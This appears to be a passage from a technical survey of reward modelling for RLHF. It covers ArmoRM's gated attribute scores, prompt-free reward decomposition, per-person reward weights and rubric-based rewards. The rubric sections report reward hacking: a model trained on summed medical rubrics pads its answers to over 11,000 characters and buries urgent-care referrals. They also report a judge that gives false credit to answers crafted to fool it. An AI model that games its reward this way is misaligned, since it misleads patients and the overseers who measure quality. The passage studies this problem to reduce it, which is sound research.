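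### Linear layers on an embedding

As described earlier, the usual reward model for a chatbot is a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's internal representation of the prompt x and answer y. This representation is called an embedding, written φ(x, y), and the reward is

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y).

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes w as a direction in the embedding space. The model predicts that people will choose A over B if the difference φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) has a positive component in that direction.

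This reward is additive in the coordinates of the embedding, but that hardly restricts it. Suppose three of the coordinates record whether an answer is detailed, whether it is correct, and whether it is both. Weights of −1, 2 and 2 then reproduce the four-cell table exactly, including the interaction. Every reward function is linear in some embedding, because the reward itself could be one of the coordinates. Training usually adjusts the embedding along with w, so it can create coordinates that capture interactions. To find out whether such a model is additive in correctness or tone, a researcher has to vary those properties in real answers and measure how the score changes.

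### ArmoRM

An additive reward model is easier to interpret when its terms are scores for qualities that people can name. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built such a model, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They argued that fixed weights are too rigid, since safety should count for a lot on prompts that could lead to dangerous answers and for little on requests for help with mathematics.

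They started from data sets that rate answers on separate attributes. Turning such ratings into comparisons loses information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. So they froze an existing Llama 3 8B reward model and fitted linear layers that use its embedding to predict ratings on 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, so a sum with positive weights would have favoured long answers. To correct for this, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

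rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity.

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated answers.

The last component is the gate, a small neural network whose only input is the embedding of the prompt. It outputs a weight gᵢ(x) for each attribute. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1. The reward is

R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) rᵢ′(x, y).

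Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on ten sets of comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss and left everything else frozen.

Here is an invented example with two attributes:

| Prompt | Weight on safety | Weight on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematics problem | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A question about poisons | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Suppose answer A scores one point higher on safety and answer B one point higher on correctness. B's reward is 0.8 higher on the mathematics prompt, and A's is 0.6 higher on the question about poisons. An extra point of safety adds 0.1 to the reward on the mathematics prompt and 0.8 on the poisons question, so prompt and safety interact with a double difference of 0.7. The gate can reverse the order of two answers, but it cannot make a higher score on an attribute reduce the reward, because no weight is negative. The positive weights in the search-ranking model of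 Zhuang and colleagues had the same effect.

For any single prompt, the weights are constants and the reward is additive in the attribute scores. An extra point of detail therefore adds the same amount to a wrong answer as to a correct one, whereas the four-cell table requires −1 for the wrong answer and +1 for the correct one. This matters because RLHF rewards a language model for finding better answers to a given prompt, and the gate applies the same weights to all of those answers.

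The verbosity correction has the same limitation. Collecting the terms gives

R = Σ gᵢrᵢ − (Σ gᵢλᵢ) × r_verbosity,

so verbosity receives a penalty that can vary with the prompt but not with the correctness of the answer. The correction removes the average link between each score and verbosity, even if length is a merit in correct answers and a fault in wrong ones.

ArmoRM could still reproduce the four-cell table if one of its attribute scores already contained the interaction, as in the compositional preference models. Every attribute score is linear in the embedding, so the weighted sum amounts to choosing one direction w for each prompt. An ordinary reward model uses the same w for all prompts, but its embedding already depends on the prompt and can contain the same interactions, so the gate adds less than it seems to. The gate's clearest benefit is that a developer can read the weights.

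### What comparisons can teach the gate

Suppose each attribute score has a part that depends only on the prompt, so that rᵢ′(x, y) = hᵢ(x) + sᵢ(x, y). For two answers A and B to the same prompt, hᵢ(x) has the same weight in both rewards, so it cancels like any other term that depends only on the prompt:

R(x, A) − R(x, B) = Σ gᵢ(x)[sᵢ(x, A) − sᵢ(x, B)].

If raters lowered their marks for every answer to a hard question by the same amount, ArmoRM's attribute scores would change but its predicted choices would not. The weights gᵢ(x) still affect those choices because they multiply attribute scores that differ between the answers.

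If two answers are equally safe, the choice between them gives no direct evidence about how much safety should count for that prompt, because safety cancels out of the comparison. If the answers to medical questions in the training data are all equally safe, the gate extrapolates its safety weight for those questions from other prompts.

### Gates compared with fixed weights

ArmoRM did well on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. The table compares it with the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its embedding:

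| Category | Bradley–Terry | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat, hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

In 2024 ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scored almost as high as a 340-billion-parameter model, which scored 89.3. But besides the gate, ArmoRM also had the attribute ratings, more comparisons and the verbosity correction. The published results don't include a version with the same 19 scores and fixed weights, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the gate.

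Later work suggests that a gate can have very little effect. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, studied a related design with unnamed scores. Five linear heads and a gate learn together from comparisons alone, in this case comparisons of Reddit replies in SHP. With the usual training, the entropy of the gate's weights was 99.6% of its maximum, so all five heads had nearly equal weight whatever the prompt.

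The researchers then added three penalties to make the gate rely on few heads for each prompt, use every head about equally often overall, and keep the heads' predictions uncorrelated. Entropy fell to 15.7% of its maximum, and the heads specialised. Among the 50 test prompts that gave a head the most weight, an average of 85% came from that head's own category, such as cooking or fiction, up from 61% before. But accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 72.9% for the nearly uniform gate and 70.7% for a single head. On these data, making the weights depend strongly on the prompt made the model easier to interpret but no better at predicting choices. Wang, Mu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the gate, which often failed to pick the strongest head in broad categories such as academic questions.

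Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, dropped the gate. Their model scores an answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context, and its reward is the plain mean of the five scores. Two large language models supplied the training ratings, following a list of 25 criteria. Each score is a linear function of a frozen Qwen3 model's internal features, passed through a logistic curve that keeps it between 1 and 5. The table gives average accuracy on four newer benchmarks:

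| Model | How it forms the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | One score | 64.7% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 19 scores, weighted by prompt | 60.0% |
| ProbeRM, 4B | Mean of five scores | 66.0% |
| ProbeRM, 8B | Mean of five scores | 68.1% |

These models differ in age, training data and underlying language model, so the table isn't a fair test of gating. The ProbeRM paper includes a more informative comparison. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on the same 8B network averaged 62.5%. Training one linear score to predict the mean of the five ratings raised this to 67.0%, and predicting the five separately raised it to 68.1%. For the 4B network, the corresponding figures were 61.3%, 65.9% and 66.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the ratings and the richer features available to the scores, while predicting the ratings separately added 1.1 points for the 8B network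 and 0.1 for the 4B.

Because the five dimensions overlap, weighting them equally gives some more influence than others. When Wang, Wu and colleagues had 200 answers rewritten to be less clear, the clarity score fell by 0.93 on average and the compliance score by 0.86. Those two drops alone lower the mean of the five scores by 0.36. Rewriting the answers to be less accurate lowered the accuracy score by 0.15 and every other score by less, so the mean fell by at most 0.15. The two sets of edits may not have been equally severe, but a developer who wants factual errors to lower the reward more than unclear writing does could not rely on the plain mean.

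Training on attribute ratings can also improve a reward model when the final reward leaves out the attribute scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network to output both an ordinary Bradley–Terry score and a set of attribute scores. They then optimised answers against the reward, using prompts from a different source than the training data and a larger reward model to measure true quality. With the standard methods they tried, true quality fell in at least one of the two kinds of optimisation. With the two-output network it kept rising, and the Bradley–Terry score alone did about as well as its average with the attribute scores. The ratings seem to have improved the embedding that both outputs share, and the rule for combining the scores mattered little.

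### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

A reward model can also depend too little on the prompt. Each pair of answers in a typical data set appears with only one prompt, so the model can reduce its loss by learning which answers look good in general. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this problem in a strong public reward model. When they replaced the prompts in its training data with others from the same data, the differences in reward between answers stayed centred on their original values.

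They split the difference in reward between answers A and B into two parts:

Δr(x, A, B) = Δr₁(x, A, B) + Δr₂(A, B).

Δr₂ is the prompt-free part, which Mao and colleagues describe as the model's preference when the prompt is unknown. Δr₁ is the prompt-related part, or whatever the prompt adds. In the terms of the four-cell table, the prompt-free reward is a main effect of the answer, and the prompt-related reward is an interaction between prompt and answer. The main effect of the prompt has already cancelled out.

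To estimate the prompt-free part, they look for the number that leaves the model with no preference on average once they subtract it:

average over prompts x′ of σ(Δr(x′, A, B) − Δr₂) = 0.5.

The left side falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so a binary search can solve for Δr₂. Suppose A leads B by 5 on its own prompt and by 0 on two others, and all three prompts count equally. The search gives a prompt-free difference of 1.05, which leaves a prompt-related difference of 3.95 on A's own prompt. The prompt-free difference is below the simple average of 1.67 because the logistic curve limits the influence of the extreme value.

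The actual method weights each prompt in proportion to the probability that a language model would produce the two answers from it. This keeps prompts that don't fit the answers from dominating the average, but it creates a problem for specialised answers. If only one prompt could plausibly have led to both answers, the equation sets Δr₂ equal to the whole difference, and the method treats the preference as prompt-free however much it depends on the prompt.

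The prompt-free differences for different pairs can also conflict. Suppose answer A leads answer B by 5, 0 and 0 on three prompts, and B leads C by 0, 5 and 0. The search gives each of these pairs a prompt-free difference of 1.05. A then leads C by 5, 5 and 0, for which the search gives 3.95 rather than the sum of the other two differences, 2.10, so no single prompt-free score per answer fits all three pairs. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their additive split may not suit every reward model. They don't use either part as a reward, but use the prompt-free part to decide which comparisons to train on. At each step, the model trains on comparisons where the prompt-free difference is small or favours the losing answer, and the rest are set aside for later. When the answers alone explain a choice, training on it would mostly strengthen a preference that ignores the prompt.

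The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%:

| Training data | Model | Standard training | Selected comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer wins 80% of the time | Llama 3.2 1B | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Includes copies with a length instruction and the opposite choice | Llama 3.2 1B | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| 300,000 general comparisons | Llama 3 8B | 72% | 82% |
| 300,000 general comparisons | Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% |

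The gains on general data are large, and the answers that the reward models selected also improved. When a model trained on SHP picked the best of 32 candidate answers, the length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 35.8% to 44.7%.

The second row comes closest to a test of interaction. The researchers copied half of the comparisons, added a request for the longest or shortest possible answer to each copied prompt, and reversed the preference label to match. The same two answers had opposite labels under the two prompts, which no prompt-free reward can fit. The improved model scored close to the 52.0% of a model trained on the original comparisons alone. However, the method favoured the original comparisons during training, so part of the recovery may come from learning less from the copies. RewardBench doesn't measure whether a model follows length instructions, so accuracy on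 new prompts with such instructions would be a more direct test.

A good reward model should have a large prompt-free preference for coherent writing over gibberish, because coherent writing is better under almost any prompt. Mao and colleagues treat a large prompt-free difference as prejudice, which is often right for length, but suppressing the prompt-free part too far could also weaken the preference for coherence.

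*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the embedding, rather than the reward, into two parts. The model computes the reward from one part. The other part holds properties such as length and flattery, and training discourages it from containing anything that predicts the reward. This should work for flattery but is riskier for length, because removing length from the reward removes both the length bias and the useful interactions between length and the prompt.

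### Weights for each person

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a single reward function has to disappoint nearly half of them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person h their own weights on a shared set of features:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

When the weights depend on the person, person and feature interact. If one more unit of humour raises the reward by 2 for one reader and lowers it by 1 for another, the double difference is 3. A person's tendency to score everything highly cancels in every comparison, just as a prompt's difficulty does. For any one person, the reward is additive in the shared features.

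Training uses comparisons labelled with anonymous rater numbers and learns the features and the raters' weights together. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights change, so fitting them is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution.

Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the average loss in training can be from the average loss on the whole population. With m raters who each make n comparisons, and the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

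(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within / n + V_between))]

with probability 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ). V_within is how much the loss varies among one person's comparisons, and V_between is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Suppose these variances are 0.04 and 0.01, and δ is 0.05:

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.150 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.148 |
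| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

More comparisons from the same 20 people barely lower the bound, because most of it comes from the chance that those 20 are unusual. The formula applies to a reward model chosen in advance. For one fitted to the data, the bound also grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have produced. One comparison per rater minimises the bound, but a developer would learn very little about each rater's weights that way, and so in practice would want several from each.

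In the main experiments, simulated users liked or disliked each of 13 properties of the text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and always chose the answer with the higher total. The model learned its own 32 features. With ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's choices on test questions. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons did not improve its predictions. Features learned from pooled choices evidently did not capture what the users disagreed about.

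Since every simulated user had additive tastes, these experiments don't show how the model would handle someone who values detail only in correct answers. The model could capture that preference only if one of the shared features represented the combination of detail and correctness, which is more likely if some of the training raters had the same preference.

Luo and colleagues obtain features that can be weighted for each person without using rater labels. They take the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers in 550,000 comparisons, then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a reward head, and a few examples determine the weights on the first 100 heads. With a 2-billion-parameter model and five examples per category, accuracy on preferences for qualities such as humour and scientific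 rigour rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. The choice of directions explains only part of this gain, because 100 random directions weighted in the same way reached 84.8%.

The most direct test on real people had a much less encouraging result. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, divide each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

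w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

The shared part w̄ is a feature's effect for everyone, and δ_u is the interaction between the feature and person u. Setting every δ_u to zero shows how much the personal parts contribute. For 200 people in the Community Alignment data set, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the full model was 3 percentage points more accurate than the public reward model it started from. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For people not in the training data, learning a personal part from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and this difference shrank to zero with more comparisons. The personal parts also gave no reliable gain on the PRISM data set, which has about a thousand raters but far fewer comparisons from each.

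| Study | Users in the test | Effect of personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | 500 simulated users with additive tastes | More accurate than one shared reward |
| Luo and colleagues | Five categories of quality | +18.6 points with 5 examples |
| Wang, Mu and colleagues | Preferences from the same benchmark as Luo and colleagues | +25.8 points with 50 examples |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 60 real people not in the training data | No gain with 5 to 50 examples |

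Personal weights helped with users defined by researchers but not with real people. Barreto and colleagues tested an intermediate case, using public reward models as stand-ins for groups of people. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most of those tests, but they kept only comparisons on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority.

People's tastes may differ despite the null result. Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could detect personal preferences by adding artificial ones. In simulated data, a user's own weights predicted choices 40 points better than another user's, and adding a strong preference to the PRISM embeddings raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker preferences. The embeddings also came from a reward model trained on pooled choices, and experiments by Barreto and colleagues suggest that such embeddings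 may have lost the features on which people differ.

Eldagla and colleagues also found a fault in some of the earlier evidence for personal weights. LoRe has the same architecture as the reward-feature model, but its reported accuracy was much higher. Its published code stored chosen answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists, which put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers, so the model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. After they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%. Barreto and colleagues had cited LoRe's experiments to support their own design.

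### Inspecting features with sparse autoencoders

ArmoRM offers a developer 19 scores to inspect, and the heads of Luo and colleagues have no labels at all. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, look for a much longer list of features inside the language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an embedding as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Llama 3 8B, their settings give about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The reward is a weighted sum of the active ones:

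r(x, y) = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. The model trains on ordinary comparisons, so nobody has to rate attributes. Afterwards, GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "calculations and programming" for feature 58353, which has a positive weight. A developer who disagrees with a weight can change it, and texts that do not activate the feature keep their scores. When the researchers did this for a set of safety features, rewards shifted on the safety data they were aiming at and changed little elsewhere.

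This makes one kind of interaction visible. If the model treats detail differently in wrong answers, there may be a feature that is active only for detailed wrong answers, and a developer could search the descriptions for it. The weights are the same for every prompt, so any dependence on context has to be in the features. Some of that dependence may be hard to see, because only the strongest 192 features count. Adding one strong feature to an answer can push a weaker one out of the top 192, which removes the weaker feature's contribution to the reward.

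The descriptions also need caution, because a list of top features is one possible account of a reward model, and another list may describe almost the same preferences. Eldagla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare their shared direction with the reward model they started from. The two gave similar scores, with correlations of 0.63 on PRISM and 0.75 on Community Alignment, but their lists of the 50 most important features barely overlapped. In a related test, they had two language models write examples of the same six concepts and measured the direction each set defined. The two directions for "repetition" were partly opposite, although both sets of examples were correct.

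### New combinations of attributes

None of these studies removes a combination of attributes from training and tests on it. RewardBench has new prompts and answers, Barreto and colleagues test on new people, as do Eldagla and colleagues, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues optimise answers to prompts from a new source. Every combination of correctness, detail and safety in these tests could have occurred in training.

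The prompt swaps used by Mao and colleagues create new combinations by pairing familiar answers with familiar prompts that they never appeared with before. Because nobody recorded which answer people prefer after a swap, the experiment shows that the model's preferences barely change, but not how often they should. Collecting human choices for the swaps that make sense, such as two general cooking tips under a different cooking question, would make the experiment a test of generalisation.

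The gap in training data that matters for a gate is a type of prompt whose compared answers never differ on some attribute. A developer could remove every comparison on medical prompts in which the two answers differ in safety, train ArmoRM's gate on the rest, and test it on the removed comparisons. Repeating the test with fixed weights would show whether the gate extrapolates better than a model that gives safety the same weight on every prompt. To test interactions among the attributes themselves, the developer could remove answers that score high on detail and low on correctness. ArmoRM and ProbeRM would both have to extrapolate additively to those answers, unless their attribute scores already reflected the interaction.

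## Combining separately judged criteria by sums, gates and conjunctions

ArmoRM and ProbeRM score every answer on the same list of qualities. A rubric reward instead uses criteria written for each prompt, such as "advises the parent to seek urgent care". A language model, called the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. Developers use rubric rewards for tasks like medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

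Developers usually set the formula by hand instead of learning it from people's preferences, although Sprejer and colleagues trained their combination of ten judges' scores. Rubric rewards are therefore weak evidence about how much interaction human preferences contain, but they show what happens when developers train a language model on an additive reward, then on a non-additive one built from the same criteria.

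### How easy criteria outweigh an essential one

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. One version of their reward is a weighted sum:

r = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever, and the rubric has one essential criterion, recommending urgent care, and four optional ones, such as mentioning fluids and light clothing. A gate can set the reward to zero when an answer misses the essential criterion:

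| Answer | Weighted sum | Sum with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care, no tips | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four tips, no urgent care | 0.55 | 0 |
| Urgent care and four tips | 1 | 1 |

The sum ranks the response with the four tips above the one with the urgent referral. This scoring is compensatory because the tips make up for the missing referral. Raising the essential criterion's weight to 3 fixes the ranking here, but 11 optional criteria would outweigh it again. To prevent this, the essential criterion's weight has to exceed the combined weight of all the optional criteria.

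Even then, a sum adds as much reward for a tip in an answer without the referral as in one with it. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the language model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes those with above-average reward more likely. If none of the answers recommends urgent care, an additive reward therefore reinforces those with the most tips.

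### The September 2026 experiment

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how a weighted sum of rubric criteria affects medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, using rubrics of about 30 criteria each. The language model Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the final results.

They measured two things on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training never used these criteria. Each trained row in the table averages three runs:

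| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a strong penalty for drifting | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
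| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by 28.1. This is overoptimisation, and most of it happened early. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in long text.

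The size of the fall depends on the judge, and it was only 8.2 points with a judge from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure), but did worse on criteria about complex responses. The direction of the change is more certain, because when two judges compared answers without seeing any rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

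The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Additive rubric rewards did less damage in other subjects. On a different set of appropriateness criteria, training on the summed reward lowered scores by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 points in creative and other writing. The researchers could not explain the improvement in writing.

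How strongly training optimises the reward also seems to matter. The compositional preference models were weighted sums too, and they resisted overoptimisation when used only to pick the best of several answers. Similarly, when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, appropriateness rose to 66.3. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation strength, because the model was copying existing answers instead of exploring its own.

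### Groups of criteria that must all hold

The all-or-nothing version in the table leaves the wording of the criteria unchanged but divides them into two to five groups. A group earns its total weight Wₖ only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

r = Σₖ Wₖ × (product of sᵢ over group k) / Σₖ Wₖ.

This creates interactions of every order within a group and none between groups. If correctness and detail formed a group with a weight of 3, a detailed, correct answer would earn 3, and answers in the other three cells of the four-cell table would earn nothing. The double difference would be 3. But a brief, correct answer would get no credit, and adding detail to a wrong answer could never lower its reward.

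Grouping criteria changes how much reward each improvement adds. Suppose a model recommends urgent care in 20% of its answers and mentions fluids in 50%, independently, and each criterion has a weight of 0.5. Under a sum, raising either rate by 10 points adds 0.05 to the average reward. If the two are grouped, so that an answer earns their combined weight only by meeting both, ten more points of urgent care still add 0.05, but ten more points of fluids add only 0.02, because most of the answers that newly mention fluids don't recommend urgent care.

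In the experiment, grouping raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss, and coverage also rose. The reward for naming an extra item fell from +7.3 points to −0.3. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points, perhaps because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group that contained it. Grouping therefore seems to have helped more by withholding credit for easy additions than by penalising omissions.

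The full method, ProRubric, has a language model rewrite each group as a paragraph ending in a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness slightly further, to 36.8. With the larger Qwen3-8B, ProRubric reached 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the sum.

The experiment does not show that strict conjunction caused the gain. The judge read each group as a whole and returned one verdict, so grouping changed the judge's task as well as the formula. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group did about as well, at 36.3. The researchers could isolate the formula's effect by having the judge rule on each criterion separately and then multiplying the verdicts in code.

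The control with tripled weights is also a weak test of whether a better sum would work. About 13.5% of criteria counted as critical. The researchers tripled their weights and set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero. If all the criteria started with equal weights, the critical ones would then have only about 38% of the positive weight, so the other criteria could still outweigh them.

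Larger groups make the reward sparse. With all the criteria in a single group, about two-thirds of the answer sets that GRPO compared had identical rewards, so they provided no training signal. Appropriateness was the same as with several groups, but coverage fell to 33.5.

Conjunctions also magnify the judge's mistakes. If each verdict is independently right 95% of the time, a perfect answer passes all eight criteria in a group only 66% of the time. Under a sum, the same answer would lose 5% of the credit on average. Asking for one verdict per group avoids multiplying errors, but then the developer can't see which criterion failed.

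Grouping did not stop the model from padding its answers. ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because the reward adds the groups' scores together, so extra material can earn credit in another group.

### A gate for essential criteria

A gate makes only the most important criteria non-compensatory. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used one to train a model that answers questions about images:

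r = m × Σ wᵢsᵢ.

The gate m is 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, and 1 otherwise. An optional criterion adds its full weight when the answer passes the gate and nothing when it doesn't, so its double difference with an essential criterion equals its weight. Optional criteria never interact with each other, and the gate cannot make a helpful feature harmful.

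The experiments used three training data sets and compared the method with ordinary training, which rewards only a checkable final answer. Average accuracy over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. Most of the questions concerned mathematics, charts, documents and general images. The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the rubric also rewarded intermediate steps and the method rescaled the scores.

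With that rescaling, whether an answer passes the gate depends on the other answers to the same prompt. Before applying the gate, the method compares all the answers on each criterion. If they all pass but their scores differ, the worst gets 0.5 and the best gets 1. An answer that scores 0.90 on two essential criteria can therefore receive 0.5 on both, and so a reward of zero, because the other answers scored 0.95.

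The gate also depends on accurate verdicts about the essential criteria. The judge was right on 95% of criteria for ordinary answers, but it wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time when answers discussed the problem without giving a final answer, and 18.0% of the time when answers were designed to fool it. Without the programs that checked extracted values such as numbers and times, these rates were 15.1% and 21.2%. When the gate opens wrongly, the answer also receives all the optional credit, so training could reinforce the mistake.

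### A graph of dependencies

Some criteria matter only when another is met. Citing evidence deserves little credit if the facts are wrong, and leaving out a medical disclaimer is a fault only in an answer that gives medical advice. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draw a graph of these dependencies for each rubric before training.

The judge first gives each criterion i a probability pᵢ of being met. The method, called GEAR, then works through the graph from prerequisites to dependants:

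qᵢ = pᵢ × product over prerequisites j of (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ).

The reward is the weighted sum of the q values. The constant λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps when its prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies.

Suppose accurate facts are a strong prerequisite for credit on "cites evidence", and the judge gives "cites evidence" a probability of 0.9. The citation receives 0.83 out of a possible 1 if the judge gives accurate facts a probability of 0.9, and 0.25 if it gives them 0.1. If the facts are accurate but the judge mistakenly gives them 0.4, the citation still receives 0.47, while a hard gate that closes below 0.5 would remove all of its credit.

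A graph can express an interaction without involving a whole group of criteria. It can reproduce the four-cell table if detail is entered as two criteria, one with a weight of −1 and no prerequisite, and one with a weight of +2 that counts only if the answer is correct. But someone has to write both criteria. The method can only reduce a criterion's contribution, and Lv and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover alternatives, mutually exclusive criteria or cycles.

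They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with each reward. The scores average both models and three benchmarks, which cover medicine, writing and law:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.5 |
| Hard gates on the same graph | 64.1 |
| Sum, with prerequisites written into the criteria | 70.2 |
| GEAR | 73.3 |

Writing the prerequisites into the criteria produced just over half of the improvement. A criterion such as "cites evidence for accurate claims" already includes the interaction between evidence and accuracy, so a plain sum of scores can capture it, as with the helpfulness score in the compositional preference models.

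HealthBench, the medical benchmark, calculates its official score as a weighted sum of criteria. Even on this additive measure, GEAR, whose reward includes interactions, beat a summed reward by 61.5 to 55.2. This suggests that GEAR made learning easier or reduced the effect of the judge's errors, and its benefit may not come from matching people's values more closely.

The graph is an extra source of mistakes. Two people checked 180 of its links and found 91.7% valid, but they did not look for missing ones. On the medical benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B, randomly rearranging the links lowered the score to 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. GEAR also removes some legitimate credit. When human annotators judged that the prerequisite held, GEAR kept 65% of the dependent criterion's credit on average, and hard gates kept 23%.

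### Leaving the combination to the judge

A developer can also show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one score, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the criteria with labels such as "essential" and "optional", then rated the answer from 1 to 10. In principle, this rating can reflect any interaction between criteria, including one where detail raises the score of a correct answer and lowers the score of a wrong one.

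Training Qwen2.5-7B on these ratings gave better results overall than training on the weighted sum, which the researchers describe as brittle because its weights are hard to tune. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, implicit aggregation scored 35.9%, against 23.9% for a judge that rated answers without a rubric, so the rubric helps even when no formula combines the verdicts.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one overall score matched ProRubric on medical appropriateness and required no grouping. In science, however, it recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost under the sum, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The science criteria often required specific derivations, and the researchers think that judging them all at once overloaded the judge.

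An overall rating is less transparent than a sum. With a sum, a developer can see that a missed referral lowered the score by 0.45 and can change that criterion's weight. An overall rating has no such breakdown, so the developer has to edit answers and see how the score changes. When the researchers did this, deleting the key advice lowered the overall score by only 1.2 points, hardly more than the 0.9 under the sum. Adding a needless, risky medical test lowered it by 4.5, although no criterion forbade it. The judge was evidently applying its own standards of good medicine, which helped here but could equally introduce its biases.

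### Unequal difficulty and unequal scores

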